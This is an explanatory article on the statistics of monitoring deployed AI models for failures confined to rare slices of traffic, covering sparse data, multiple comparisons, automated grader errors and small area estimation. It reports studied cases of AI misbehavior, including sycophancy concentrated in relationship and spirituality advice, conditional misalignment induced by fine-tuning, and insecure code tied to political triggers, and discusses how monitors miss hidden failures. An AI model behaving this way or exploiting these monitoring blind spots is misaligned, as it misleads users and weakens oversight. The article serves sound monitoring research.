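# Detecting AI misbehavior in rare deployment contexts: small samples, many comparisons and concealed failures

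## Why averages miss failures confined to one context

Companies use the same artificial intelligence (AI) model in many languages, on many topics and for many kinds of customer. A model that behaves well in nearly all of these contexts can still behave badly in one. For example, it may give reckless medical advice only in Tagalog, or write insecure software only for hospitals. Such a failure is hard to find in usage records, mostly for statistical reasons. A failure in a small part of the traffic leaves few traces, and the rest of the traffic produces many patterns that look the same by chance.

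In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use "monitoring" to mean any measurement of a system that is already at least partly in operation. They argue that testing before release remains useful but mostly takes place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use.

A *slice* is a subset of traffic that shares a property, such as language, topic, tool or customer type. Evaluators often choose slices in advance and compare performance between them, but they can also use software to search for groups on which a model does badly. *BehaviorBox* (2025) traces this second task, called slice finding, to work from 2018. A *localized failure* is misbehavior that is much more common in one or a few slices than elsewhere. Medical imaging researchers have an older name for much the same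 thing, "hidden stratification". *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier with high overall accuracy that consistently misses a rare but aggressive type of cancer.

### Localized failures in practice

Some failures confined to one context are easy to see once someone splits the data by topic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a grader to check roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked the company's model, Claude, for advice. A *grader* is an automated judge, usually a language model, that labels each response as misbehavior or not. This one checked for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, and found it in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Some 4,500 of the conversations were about relationships, so luck can hardly explain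 the difference between 9% and 25%.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins more and more often in their metaphors. For some months, the overall frequency did not look especially alarming. OpenAI then divided the traffic by the personality users had selected and found that one option, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate about 78 times as high as in the rest of the traffic. This breakdown led OpenAI to the cause, a training reward for the Nerdy style that favored creature metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, but a harmful one could be concentrated in a single context in the same way.

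The problem is worse when the overall test includes nothing from the context where the model fails, because more data from the same test won't expose the failure. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on unobjectionable examples in which selection by sex is normal, such as animal breeding. Its rate of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality among people rose from 0.6% to 34.4%, while its rate on a general misalignment benchmark stayed at 0.0%. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to generic questions. When the researchers moved three of the questions to a marine setting, for instance by changing boredom on a road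 trip to boredom on a fishing trip, between 1.4% and 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

### What one bad slice does to the average

Real traffic includes the bad slice, at least in principle, but that slice moves the average very little. As an invented example, suppose a company divides its traffic into 1,000 equal slices and grades 200 responses from each every week, 200,000 in all. The true misbehavior rate is 0.5% in 999 slices and 2.5% in the remaining one. For simplicity, assume that the grader never errs (real graders do) and that each response fails independently of the others.

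The overall rate is then (999 × 0.5% + 2.5%) / 1,000, or 0.502%. Without the bad slice it would be 0.500%.

Whether anyone could notice that difference depends on the *standard error*, the typical gap that chance creates between the rate in a sample and the true rate. For a true rate p and a sample of n responses, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5% and n = 200,000, the standard error is about 0.016 percentage points, eight times the 0.002-point shift the company is looking for. The bad slice adds four failures to a weekly total of about 1,000, which already varies by about 32 from week to week. For the shift to reach even twice the standard error, the company would have to grade about 50 million responses, which would take nearly five years at this pace. It would also have to know, just as precisely, what the rate would have been without the bad slice.

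Averages can miss more severe failures too. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) considers a regulator that allows a failure rate of 5% and a system that fails 15% of the time in a subgroup making up 1% of its use, and 2% of the time elsewhere. The overall failure rate is 2.13%. If an audit draws 400 cases at random and allows up to 11 failures, the system passes 85% of the time. With 1,600 cases, it passes practically always. Enlarging the audit doesn't help find the subgroup because it measures the overall rate more precisely, and that rate is below the limit. A 400-case audit contains about four cases from the subgroup. deVadoss finds that an auditor needs 312 cases from the subgroup to vouch for it, which means 31,200 cases in total if the auditor samples use at random.

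### Sparse data

The natural remedy is to compute a separate rate for each slice from that slice's data alone, which is called a *direct estimate*. In the example, the company can expect 5 failures among the 200 responses from the bad slice and 1 among the 200 from an ordinary slice, but these are averages over many weeks. The standard error of the direct estimate in an ordinary slice is 0.5 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. In any given week, about 37% of the ordinary slices have no failures, and others have two or three. The bad slice has two failures or fewer in about 12% of weeks, as do 92% of the ordinary slices in any given week.

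The *p-value* of a result is the probability that an ordinary slice would produce a result at least as extreme. For five failures in 200 responses, the p-value is 0.35%. The *power* of a method is the probability that it flags a bad slice. Flagging every slice with five or more failures has a power of 56%, so the company misses the bad slice in 44% of weeks.

Many real audits have fewer than two hundred responses per slice. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, examined a published classifier that screens TikTok clips for material unsuitable for children by combining video, speech and on-screen text. Their reconstruction of it correctly flagged or passed 94.94% of 790 test clips. They then divided the clips by language into 482 in Vietnamese, 234 in English and 74 in which the software could not confidently detect a language. In this last group the false-positive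 rate, the share of safe clips wrongly flagged, was 16.67%, compared with 8.70% in English. A gap of 8 points would mean that creators in one group run nearly twice the risk of a wrongful flag.

But only safe clips can yield false positives, and most of the test clips were deliberately unsafe. The classifier flagged 2 of the 12 safe clips in the group without a detected language and 4 of the 46 in English. With one fewer error, the first group's rate would have been 8.33%, slightly below English's 8.70%. The 95% confidence interval for the first group's rate, a range of true rates compatible with the data, ran from 4.7% to 44.8%. The p-value for the gap between the groups was 0.59, so two groups with identical true rates would show a gap at least this large more often than not. Subasi and Chudziak made six such comparisons, three for false positives and three for missed harmful clips, and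 no p-value fell below their 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

This result doesn't show that the classifier treats the groups equally. Subasi and Chudziak estimate by simulation that the comparison had about 11% power, so if the true rates differed by as much as the measured ones did, the audit would still have missed the difference about nine times in ten. For the audit to have 80% power, the false-positive rate in the small group would have had to be around 45–50%. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends that auditors treat such a subgroup as unresolved and look for other kinds of evidence, such as how the decision procedure works. In the TikTok audit, for example, the classifier reads only the first 64 word fragments of a clip's text. Vietnamese breaks into more fragments than English, so the median Vietnamese clip keeps 57.4% of its text, compared with 76.2% for English.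 That difference was narrowly significant, because the comparison could include every clip with text. It is still unknown whether the difference changes any decisions.

Twelve clips is an extreme case, but small samples are common. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict clinical risk, estimates that detecting a 5-point gap in error rates with 80% power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of its 78 subgroups came close to that size. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

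### Many comparisons

Sparse data makes a bad slice easy to overlook, and having many slices makes some ordinary ones look bad. An ordinary slice has only a 0.35% chance of reaching five failures in a week, but the company checks 999 of them. On average, about 3.5 reach five failures each week by chance, and at least one does in 97% of weeks. A slice with five or more failures therefore has only about a one in seven chance of being the bad one. The tiny p-value is still correct, but it describes a single ordinary slice and doesn't account for how many there are.

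Moving the cutoff trades one problem for the other:

| Failures needed to flag a slice | Ordinary slices flagged per week (average) | Chance of flagging the bad slice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 80 | 88% |
| 4 or more | 19 | 74% |
| 5 or more | 3.5 | 56% |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 38% |
| 7 or more | 0.08 | 24% |

The usual p-value cutoff of 5% corresponds to the row for four failures, with 19 false alarms a week. A company that doesn't know its ordinary failure rate can still use its own data to see what patterns chance produces. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) leaves every label that describes a response in place and shuffles the errors among the responses. Any link between a label and the errors after the shuffle must be due to chance, because the shuffle was random.

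For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to write code under 121 variations of the prompt and collected 250 responses to each. The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time at baseline and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gave the vulnerability rate for that one very specific scenario but not for the others.

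As a rough calculation, if the 19% is exact and the 250 responses are independent (they were actually five attempts at each of 50 tasks), a single harmless variation would reach 27.2% about once in a thousand tries. The chance that at least one of 120 harmless variations would reach it is about one in nine. The Tibet figure is therefore suggestive, but much weaker evidence than it looks in isolation. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code for mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, and a pattern across related phrases is harder to attribute to chance. Readers could judge for themselves with the rates for all 121 variations.

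### The steps of a monitoring system

A system that monitors traffic slice by slice works in steps, and either problem can arise at several of them. The first is labeling, where the grader marks each sampled response as misbehavior or not. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable reference labels among the main obstacles to monitoring. If the true misbehavior rate is 0.5%, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of good responses produces more false failures than real ones.

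Next, the system estimates a rate and its uncertainty for every slice, using either that slice's data alone or data from the other slices as well. One participant in the workshops behind the NIST report complained that practitioners ignore this uncertainty. The step also depends on someone having defined a slice that captures the failure, which is doubtful if an attacker, a developer or the model itself has deliberately hidden the failure.

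The system then tests which slices stand out more than chance would explain, ideally with a cutoff that adjusts for the number of slices. To confirm an alarm, it grades fresh responses from the flagged slices. With another 200 responses per slice and the same cutoff of five, the 3.5 weekly false alarms fall to about 0.01. However, the bad slice is flagged in both rounds only 32% of the time, so a larger second sample is worthwhile. Somebody must then decide what to do about a confirmed alarm, and workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that the plan is often unclear.

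The system repeats all of this every week on new traffic, perhaps with a new version of the model. Over a year, the rule of five failures alone would flag ordinary slices about 184 times.

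## Mistakes by the automated graders

So far the running example has assumed a grader that never makes mistakes. Two numbers describe how often a real grader is right. *Sensitivity* is the share of misbehaving responses that it flags. *Specificity* is the share of good responses that it doesn't flag, or one minus the false-positive rate. Measuring either one requires comparing the grader's labels with trusted labels, usually from a person.

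Suppose the grader flags 90% of misbehavior (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of good responses (a specificity of 99%). In an ordinary slice, where 0.5% of responses are misbehavior, it correctly flags 0.45% of all responses and wrongly flags almost 1%. It therefore flags about 1.4% of responses in total, nearly three times the true rate, and roughly two thirds of those flags are false.

These errors make a bad slice harder to detect even when they occur at the same rate in every slice. An ordinary slice now averages 2.9 flags per 200 responses instead of one failure, so the old cutoff of five would flag about 165 ordinary slices a week. Raising the cutoff to nine reduces that to 2.7, but the bad slice averages only 6.5 flags and reaches nine in just 20% of weeks. With a perfect grader, the company would detect it in 56% of weeks, with about the same number of false alarms.

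### Errors that differ between slices

Now suppose that one of the ordinary slices contains responses in a language the grader handles badly, and that the grader wrongly flags 4% of the good responses there.

| Slice | True rate | False-positive rate | Flagged | Weeks with nine or more flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 1% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad | 2.5% | 1% | 3.2% | 20% |
| Ordinary but misgraded | 0.5% | 4% | 4.4% | 53% |

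The grader flags more responses in the misgraded slice than in the slice where the model really misbehaves more often. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix this, because the extra flags come from the grader's mistakes rather than chance. A stricter cutoff would exclude the bad slice before the misgraded one. Grading new responses doesn't help either, because the grader would repeat its mistake. It would flag about 89 of 2,000 new responses from the misgraded slice, compared with 29 from an ordinary slice.

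Graders can also make the opposite error and miss real misbehavior. If the grader caught only 30% of the misbehavior in the bad slice, it would flag 1.7% of responses there, barely more than in an ordinary slice. Frequent misbehavior and poor detection could plausibly occur together, because the monitored model and the grader may well handle the same languages badly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) therefore advises platforms not to treat a lack of flags in a barely supported language as evidence that nothing harmful happened. It also asks developers to publish false-positive and false-negative rates for each language and dialect.

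There is good evidence that graders' errors vary by language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test in which staff at government AI safety institutes checked a grader's labels in ten languages. They disagreed with the grader on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French, and on no more than 5% in four of the languages. Most often, the model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the grader had accepted the response. These rates are not directly comparable with the running example, because the prompts were chosen to provoke failures. Some of the disagreement also comes from the staff's own inconsistency.

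The direction of the errors can also vary. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up exercise on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. One automated grader disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. Both were generally more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. A company that used these graders' labels to compare languages would therefore make the agents' results in Mandarin look worse, relative to the other languages, than they were.

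In such comparisons, the model's responses also differ between languages, so some may be harder to grade. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by translating the same answers into five languages and giving every version to six graders. Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts matched across languages 94% of the time on answers about violence and other overt harms, but 80% of the time on advice and automated decisions in regulated fields such as finance. GPT-4o-Mini gave every answer in the second group the same verdict, so its verdicts matched perfectly across languages but could not reveal any differences between answers.

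*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models in 25 languages and found that their judgments were least consistent in languages with little training data. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. All these graders are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the measured error sizes may be out of date. Few researchers check their graders for errors, however. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used such graders and finds that researchers tend to overtrust them and commonly rely on just one.

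A grader's accuracy also depends on the topic. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measures graders using Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology when it graded another model's answers to exam questions.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that, in a test of hate speech detection, the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of this gap arose because 8 of the 13 false positives about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, and the test had no such items for some other groups. On comparable sentences, the rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8). The cause of the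 gap matters for judging whether GLM is prejudiced, but whatever the cause, a monitoring system will produce more false flags in a slice whose users often write such sentences.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the company knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backward from the flag rate. Flags come from misbehavior that the grader catches and from good responses that it wrongly flags:

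flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flag rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978, which has mostly been used to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The denominator is Youden's J. For an ordinary slice, the formula gives (1.445% + 99% − 100%) / 89% = 0.5%, which is the correct rate.

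The company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the grader have labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both the calibration set and the test data. They simulated a grader with error rates of 10% and 30%, using 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration responses. Intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

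The simulation covered accuracies from 0% to 100%, however, and the correction is much less useful when the rate is very close to zero. In the running example, it subtracts the 1% false positive rate from 1.445%, so a small mistake in the 1% changes the estimate a lot. The company would estimate a misbehavior rate of 0.05% if it believed that the specificity was 98.6% instead of 99%, and 0.95% if it believed that it was 99.4%.

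Random variation in the slice adds further error. In 21% of weeks, an ordinary slice has one flag or none, and the formula returns a negative rate. Even when sensitivity and specificity are known exactly, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for a perfect grader. A small J magnifies any error in the numerator, because the formula divides by J. Fiedler notes that epidemiologists have known for two decades that the corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw one.

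Measuring specificity well enough takes a lot of human work. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, people must confirm about 2,000 good responses to reduce specificity's contribution to the standard error to 0.25 percentage points, which is half the ordinary misbehavior rate. By comparison, the smallest group in Subasi and Chudziak's TikTok audit had 12 safe clips.

Measuring the grader once, on 2,000 responses from all the traffic, and applying the result everywhere assumes that its error rates are the same in every slice, which is the assumption in doubt. The formula would then return 3.9% for the misgraded slice, well above the 2.5% it returns for the bad slice. A shared correction puts the rates on the right scale on average, but it can never change which of two slices looks worse, because it subtracts the same number from every flag rate and divides by the same number.

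Fiedler found an equally serious failure when applying the same correction to two models being compared. In the biology questions, the grader's J differed so much between the models that the corrected comparison ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model and the difference in J, all with confidence intervals. It makes sense to do the same for slices.

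Two other methods also start from the grader's error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the flag rate as it is and adjusts the limit it is compared with. If the company wants to show that misbehavior is below 1%, the equivalent limit for flags is 1% + 89% × 1%, or 1.89%, which the method then lowers to allow for uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, all practical methods did clearly worse than one given the grader's exact error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds bounds on the error rates into the estimate, and has a version for graders whose accuracy is uneven. Even correct bounds can leave the true rate very uncertain. If the company knows only that the false-positive rate in a slice is between 0.5% and 4%, a flag rate of 4.4% is compatible with any true rate from 0.5% to 4.4%.

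### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose a method that doesn't require anyone to know the grader's sensitivity or specificity. It has four steps:

1. The grader labels every response in the slice, which gives a flag rate.
2. People label a random subset of the responses.
3. For each response in the subset, the company subtracts the human label from the grader's label, counting misbehavior as 1 and good behavior as 0. The average difference is the grader's bias.
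4. The company subtracts this bias from the flag rate.

Suppose the grader flags 443 of 10,000 responses in the misgraded slice. People label another 1,000 randomly chosen responses and find that the grader wrongly flagged 40 and missed one case of misbehavior. The measured bias is (40 − 1) / 1,000, or 3.9%, so the estimated rate of misbehavior is 4.43% − 3.9%, or 0.53%, and the slice is ordinary. The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the grader is, as long as the labeled subset is random.

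The company would have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the grader. The estimate that uses the grader has a standard error of 0.66 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for the 1,000 human labels alone.

A variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Prediction-powered inference replaces the variation in the human labels with the variation in the disagreements between people and the grader. This lowers the variance when misbehavior is common and disagreement is rare. In an ordinary slice of the running example, people and the grader disagree on 1.05% of responses, more than twice the misbehavior rate, so even with unlimited machine labels the variance is 2.1 times that of the human labels alone. In the bad slice, where misbehavior is more common, the variance is half that of the human labels alone. Chen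 and colleagues prove that the Rogan–Gladen correction has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference if the calibration labels come from the same kind of random sample.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader's labels a weight between zero and one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that, with a suitable weight, the estimate's variance is no larger than it would be with the human labels alone. In an ordinary slice, the best weight by Chen and colleagues' formula is about 0.31, which saves at most 28% of the human labels. To get a standard error of 0.5 points, people would have to label about 145 responses per slice instead of 200. For 1,000 slices, that is 145,000 labels a week, and at two minutes per label the company would need about 120 full-time reviewers.

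Labeling only twenty responses per slice would take less work, but it would usually reveal no bias. The grader and the reviewers would agree on all twenty responses, making the measured bias zero, in 81% of ordinary slices and 44% of the time in the misgraded slice.

Using old labels in place of new ones is risky. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if misbehavior was more or less common in the labeled data than it is now. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid after such a change as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to a statistical software library, describes prediction-powered monitoring with new human labels in every batch of production data.

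### Reading the flagged responses

If the aim is to find bad slices and not to estimate every rate, people can read only the responses the grader flags, which takes less work. In the running example, that is about 2,900 responses a week, enough to occupy two or three reviewers. Assuming they make no mistakes, they would reject about 90% of the flags in the misgraded slice, which would then look ordinary again, and confirm 70% of those in the bad slice. With the false flags removed, the company could return to its cutoff of five and have 2.3 false alarms a week and a power of 47%, not far below the 56% of a perfect grader.

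Reviewing flagged responses corrects only false positives, because the reviewer never sees the misbehavior that the grader missed. Misses seem to be more common than false positives in several of the languages above. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports the same pattern in a sample of 400 safety judgments, where the grader accepted 33 harmful responses and flagged 15 harmless ones.

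People therefore have to read some unflagged responses as well, preferably in the slices where they have most reason to doubt the grader. If the grader missed 70% of the misbehavior in the bad slice, about one in 56 of the unflagged responses there would be misbehavior. A reviewer who read 200 of them could expect to find three or four cases. In an ordinary slice, where the grader has normal sensitivity, about one in 2,000 unflagged responses would be misbehavior.

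### Modeling graders and slices together

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), offer a more general way to find out where a grader departs from people. They use a family of regressions called generalized linear models, which express the expected score, after a suitable transformation g, as a sum of effects:

g(expected score) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …

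Separate X variables can record who graded the response, which model wrote it, and how long it is. Each β measures the effect of one of these properties while holding the others fixed. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a probability distribution for each β instead of a single number.

In the paper's first example, a researcher and a grader both score the same 100 answers from 1 to 10. The regression codes the grader as +1 and the researcher as −1, so 2β₁ is the systematic difference between their scores. The grader is stricter in this example, and the 95% interval excludes zero. Adding a term for the model that wrote each answer lets the researcher compare two models and assess the grader in the same analysis. Adding a term for each combination of grader and model, called an interaction, shows whether a grader favors its own answers. The examples show how to look for such biases, but they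 use simulated data and so don't measure how large the biases are in real graders. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short summary for a wider audience, adds that the framework can handle pass-or-fail labels and counts.

For localized failures, it makes sense to add an interaction between grader and slice, which would show that the grader is stricter than people in one language only. This interaction can mislead when misbehavior is rare. For pass-or-fail labels, the usual regression works with odds, the probability of a flag divided by the probability of no flag. With a grader that has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the odds of a flag are 2.9 times those from human labels in an ordinary slice but only 1.3 times in the bad slice. The regression would find an interaction, and the grader would seem unusually lenient in the bad slice, although its error rates are the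 same in both. The company can avoid this by predicting the grader's label from the human label and the slice, which estimates sensitivity and specificity separately.

The regression doesn't remove the need for human labels. With twenty labels per slice, an interaction estimated separately for each slice would be mostly noise. Dubois and colleagues' framework allows for hierarchical models, which use data from all the slices to estimate each one. Prediction-powered adaptive shrinkage similarly combines information across slices for rates that the company has already corrected with human labels.

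## Borrowing information across slices

Even with a perfect grader, 200 responses are too few to measure a failure rate of 0.5%. Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when a national survey reaches only a few dozen people in each district. They address it with *small area estimation*, which uses data from all the districts to improve the estimate for each one. An "area" can be any subgroup, so the methods also suit slices of AI traffic.

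Demographers have long used indirect methods to estimate local populations between censuses (Rao and Rao, 2026, *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation*). In 1979 Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published a model for estimating average income in small places, and it is still the most common approach. The US government used small area estimates of income and poverty to help allocate more than $14 billion in 2013 (Kawano, Parker and Li, 2026, *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation*).

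Statistical agencies have rules for when an area has too little data of its own. Wakefield, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation*, cite a Statistics Canada guideline against publishing an estimate whose standard error is more than a third of the estimate. In the running example, the standard error for an ordinary slice is three times this limit, so to meet it the company would have to grade about 1,800 responses in each slice instead of 200.

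### Direct, synthetic and composite estimates

A direct estimate, which uses one slice's data alone, is right on average but noisy when the slice is small.

A *synthetic estimate* predicts misbehavior in a slice from the slice's known properties, using a regression fitted to all the slices. For instance, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, suggest using a language model's accuracy on sports questions in general to help estimate its accuracy on questions about running. If the company knows no useful properties, the regression predicts the overall average for every slice.

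A synthetic estimate varies little by chance because it draws on so much data, and it is available even for a slice with no graded responses. But it can be biased. Two slices with the same properties get the same estimate even if the AI model misbehaves in only one of them, and grading more responses from that slice hardly reduces the bias.

A *composite estimate* is a weighted average of the two estimates. The direct estimate should get more weight in slices with more data.

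### The Fay–Herriot model

Fay and Herriot's model provides that weight. It has two levels:

direct estimate = true rate + sampling error

true rate = regression prediction + slice effect

The sampling error has variance D, which is smaller in slices with more responses. The slice effect is what the regression doesn't predict about a slice, and its variance, A, is the same for all slices. The standard version assumes that the sampling error and the slice effect are normally distributed and that D is known.

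If the direct estimate gets weight w and the synthetic estimate gets 1 − w, the composite estimate has an expected squared error of w²D + (1 − w)²A. This is smallest when

w = A / (A + D)

At that weight, the expected squared error is w × D, which is lower than both the direct estimate's error (D) and the synthetic estimate's (A). Rao and Rao point out that the gain over the direct estimate is largest when D is much larger than A.

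The company doesn't know A but can estimate it from the gaps between the direct estimates and the regression's predictions. These gaps reflect both sampling error and real differences, so Fogliato and colleagues average the squared gaps and subtract the average D. If the result is negative, they set A to zero, and the composite estimate then ignores the direct estimates. Some newer methods always return a positive A. Estimating A and the regression adds some error, but this becomes small when there are many slices.

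A different example shows the weights better, because the running example's slices are all the same size and its failure rate is too low for the statistical model to work. Suppose the company measures how often its AI model needlessly refuses a request. The regression predicts a rate of 10% for each of two slices, and true rates typically differ from the prediction by 3 percentage points, so A is 9 squared percentage points. D is p(1 − p)/n, as before, with p set to the predicted 10%.

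| Slice | Refusals / responses | Direct estimate | D | Weight on direct estimate | Composite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 320 / 2,000 | 16% | 0.45 | 9 / 9.45 = 95% | 15.7% |
| Small | 8 / 50 | 16% | 18 | 9 / 27 = 33% | 12.0% |

Both slices have the same direct estimate, but in the small one it could easily be the result of bad luck, so the model moves it two thirds of the way to 10%. This reduces the typical error in the small slice to 2.4 points, compared with 4.2 for the direct estimate and 3.0 for the synthetic one. In the large slice, the typical error hardly changes.

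### Slices with no failures

In the table, D comes from the predicted rate. Survey statisticians usually start instead from a variance estimated from each area's own data, because survey designs are often complicated. This causes trouble when events are rare, because a sample that happens to contain few events gets a low estimated variance and therefore too much weight. If the small slice had only one refusal among its 50 responses, a variance based on the direct estimate of 2% would be 3.9 instead of 18. The weight on the direct estimate would rise from 33% to 70%, and the composite estimate would be 4.4% instead of 7.3%.

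When there are no refusals, the estimated variance is zero, so the direct estimate gets all the weight. The model's estimated rate is then exactly 0%, with no uncertainty.

In the running example, the model would estimate a failure rate of zero for about 370 ordinary slices each week. The regression's estimate would also be too low, because it gives more weight to slices with smaller variances. If the company used the correct value of A and estimated each D from the slice's own data, the fitted average failure rate would be about 0.013% instead of 0.5%.

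Converting rates to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), doesn't help here because a rate of zero has no finite log-odds. Many analysts start with this conversion because it keeps estimates between 0% and 100%.

When responses are independent, the simplest repair is to calculate every D from a predicted or overall rate, as in the table. For complicated surveys, statisticians can fit a formula that predicts an area's variance from its rate and other properties. Another repair is to add a little imaginary data. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mapped the share of pregnant women in Kenya who had at least four antenatal visits. The survey sampled households in clusters, and in 12 of 300 areas the variance was zero, nearly zero or impossible to calculate. Dong and colleagues gave each of these areas one "phantom"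 cluster with the average rate of the surrounding county.

Wakefield and colleagues automated this idea with a procedure that adds phantom clusters with the national urban or rural rate. They applied it to a 2018 survey of wasting, a form of acute undernutrition, among young children in Zambia. The national rate was 4.2%. Of 115 districts, 3 had no data and another 24 had no usable variance, including 19 where the survey found no wasted children.

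The repair can change which areas look worst. In Lavushimanda district, the survey found wasting in 2 of 22 children in one cluster and 3 of 33 in another. Both rates are 9.1%, and the formula relies on differences between clusters, so it gave a variance of zero. Without the repair, Wakefield and colleagues had to treat the district's data as missing and predict its rate from its neighbors. They estimated a rate of 5.1%, which ranked Lavushimanda 35th worst and gave it a 22% chance of being among the worst fifth of districts. With the repair, the estimate was 7.4%, the rank was 7th worst and the chance was 90%. A monitoring system that discards slices with unusable variances could miss a bad slice in the same way.

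Wakefield and colleagues also simulated 1,000 surveys and calculated direct estimates with intervals meant to contain the true rate 80% of the time. Every version of the intervals contained it less often than that, but repairing only the unusable variances came closest. The researchers don't settle what share of areas an analyst can reasonably repair. About a fifth of areas needed repair in Zambia, and more than a third would in the running example, so for rare failures it seems better to choose a model that doesn't need the repair.

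### Modeling the counts directly

The *beta-binomial model* works with the number of failures and never needs an estimated variance for each slice. It also has two levels:

number of failures ~ Binomial(n, true rate)

true rate ~ Beta(a, b)

The symbol ~ means "follows the distribution". The binomial distribution describes how many of n independent responses fail when each has the same chance of failing. The beta distribution describes how the true rates vary across slices. It only allows values between 0 and 1, and its average is a / (a + b). Once the company has counted the failures in a slice, its estimate of the true rate is

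(failures + a) / (n + a + b)

The company would get the same estimate by adding a + b phantom responses, a of them failures, to every slice. It is also a composite estimate, in which the direct estimate gets weight n / (n + a + b). That weight equals A / (A + D) if D is the average sampling variance across the possible true rates. The company chooses a and b so that the model reproduces the spread of failure counts across all the slices, including the many zeros.

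Suppose true rates vary more than in the running example, and the fit gives a = 1 and b = 199. A slice with no failures in 200 responses gets an estimate of 1/400, or 0.25%, with a 95% interval from about 0.01% to 0.92%. The Fay–Herriot model with a sampling variance of zero would have given an estimate of 0% with no uncertainty. A slice with five failures in 200 responses gets an estimate of 6/400, or 1.5%, compared with a direct estimate of 2.5%. In the running example, where all but one of the true rates are identical, a + b would be about 12,500. The model would then pull every estimate, including the bad slice's, almost all the way to the average.

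Responses are often not independent, because several may come from the same user or from repeated attempts at the same task, as in CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek. Dong and colleagues account for this kind of dependence with the beta-binomial distribution. They model a separate count for each cluster of related observations and use a regression on the log-odds scale to link the clusters to areas and to known properties. For AI traffic, a cluster could be a user or a prompt.

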